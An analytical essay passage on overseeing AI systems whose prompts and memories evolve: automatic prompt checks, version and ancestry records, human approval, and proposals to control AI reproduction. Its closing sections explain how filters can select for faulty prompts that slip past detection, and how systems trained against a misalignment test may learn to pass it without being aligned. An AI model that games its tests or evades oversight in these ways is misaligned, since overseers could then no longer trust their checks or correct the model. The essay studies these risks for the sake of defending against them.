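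A new prompt must also pass automatic checks for lost quality. LinkedIn then introduces it in stages and can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. The automatic scores cover, among other things, whether answers match the retrieved help articles, whether the agent understood the request and whether it used its tools correctly. A language model does much of this scoring. On 100 support chats, the full set of automatic scores agreed with human labels 87% of the time. People periodically label samples to calibrate the scores, but the paper doesn't mention anyone approving each new prompt.

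In a two-week trial with live users, the share of product questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. Satisfaction scores and moderation incidents got no worse. The trial changed the prompts, the retrieval of articles and the evaluation process together, so it can't show how much the evolved prompts contributed. Rule violations were not reported separately.

LinkedIn's most useful precaution may be that its agent carries information from one session to the next only after that information has been evaluated and given a version number. Claude Code's auto memory, by contrast, takes effect in the next session without approval.

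### Tests, records and approval

After the April problem, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also built tools that make changes easier to review. Changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

Rare failures remain hard to find in testing, since a developer needs about 30,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Gradual release gives more opportunities to find them, but some users will experience them first.

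Tests also need to cover behaviours that nobody meant to change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track untargeted traits while developers train a model's weights. The same method would work for prompts, but it covers only the traits that someone has chosen to measure.

A developer can require the rewriting model to explain its edits. *SafeEvolve* (2026) requires a model that proposes a new safety prompt to give a reason, the expected effect on safety, the expected loss of usefulness and a note on how to undo the change. It also instructs the model to keep the edit small enough to audit. The reason may be wrong, since the same model wrote both the edit and its justification. But reviewers could check the predicted effects against test results and learn how far to trust later predictions.

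Version records let reviewers undo a change, and ancestry records let them trace where else it spread. When a note contains a false belief, as in the robot experiment, deleting it doesn't correct the notes and programs that later sessions based on it. If each file lists its sources, reviewers can find those descendants and retest them. Ancestry records are less useful for a method like OPRO, where a prompt may have 20 parents, and they are incomplete whenever someone pastes text without recording its origin.

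Human approval is most practical when there is little to approve. Biddulph and Carroll point out that an optimisation run ends in a single prompt, which a person can inspect carefully. Approving every note an agent writes would take far more effort, and reviewers might start to accept notes without reading them. A company could instead require approval only before a note reaches other agents, such as through a shared file. This would leave mistakes within one project unreviewed but block one of the ways they spread.

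### Proposals to control reproduction

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting the replication of AI systems, treating variants of models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that reproduction stay under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete".

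*Robot Evolution* suggests that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit how many it builds each day, test new robots before release, and shut down to halt evolution. A single facility is feasible because building a robot takes printers and assembly equipment. Central control of prompts would be very hard to enforce because anyone can copy a prompt in seconds. Authorities could more realistically control the resources needed to carry out a prompt, such as computing power, accounts and access to tools.

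Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new copies by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and can be inherited.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, user engagement, profit or success at evading controls.
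- It can act on its environment through a browser, cloud services, robots or similar means.

Unlike the five conditions for unsupervised inheritance through agent-written text, these include replication and access to the outside world but leave out whether anyone reviews the text.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records for system prompts, memory, tools and several other components. They could release a system only if, among other requirements, it did not acquire cloud computing itself or deploy itself unsupervised, its risky tool use was logged independently, and tests showed that it could still be shut down in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would be signed and revocable.

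The proposal focuses on the right part of the system, since testing the model alone would miss its inherited instructions. But Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, and most of their requirements are prohibitions or safeguards without numerical limits. LinkedIn's system has lasting prompts, variation and selection, but if a new prompt goes live after passing automatic checks, it's unclear whether that counts as unsupervised self-deployment. An auditor would need a rule for such cases. The letter is short, contains no data and doesn't provide one.

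### What a filter selects for

The HUN-REN centre also reports an objection that applies to all of these controls. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it. For prompts, this could happen without any intention to escape, because the only faulty prompts that leave offspring are those the filter misses. Human approval would have the same effect if reviewers favoured prompts that merely read well.

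*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* replies with an example in which 90 of every 100 AI systems a company trains are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers don't want. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems and 10% of the misaligned ones. If the company trains systems to pass the test, they may learn to pass it without becoming aligned, and the chance that a passing system is aligned could stay near 10%.

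If the company instead applies the test only after training and discards every system that fails, nine aligned and nine misaligned systems will pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The benefit shrinks with worse odds, according to the post. If only 1% of systems are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance rises only to about 2%.

This reply is good for a test that a company applies once to finished prompts, but weaker for a filter inside an evolutionary loop, because the survivors become parents. Suppose nine safe and nine faulty prompts pass. Their offspring inherit whatever let them pass, so applying the same filter again removes none of them. If the faulty prompts also score better and leave twice as many offspring, their share rises from half to two thirds in one generation and to four fifths in the next. The filter still removes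 the faults it can detect, but it does not stop the others from spreading.

Developers can therefore use some tests during the search and save others for the end. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of alignment work better in training and others work better when held back. The rewriting model shouldn't see results from the reserved tests, or it may fix only the examples that failed. If the final prompt fails, starting a new search from fresh prompts is safer than revising the failed one.

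A second reserved test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. With the same error rates, it would pass about eight of the nine safe prompts and one of the nine faulty ones, so roughly 90% of the remaining prompts would be safe. A second test that missed the same rare fault as the first would add much less.
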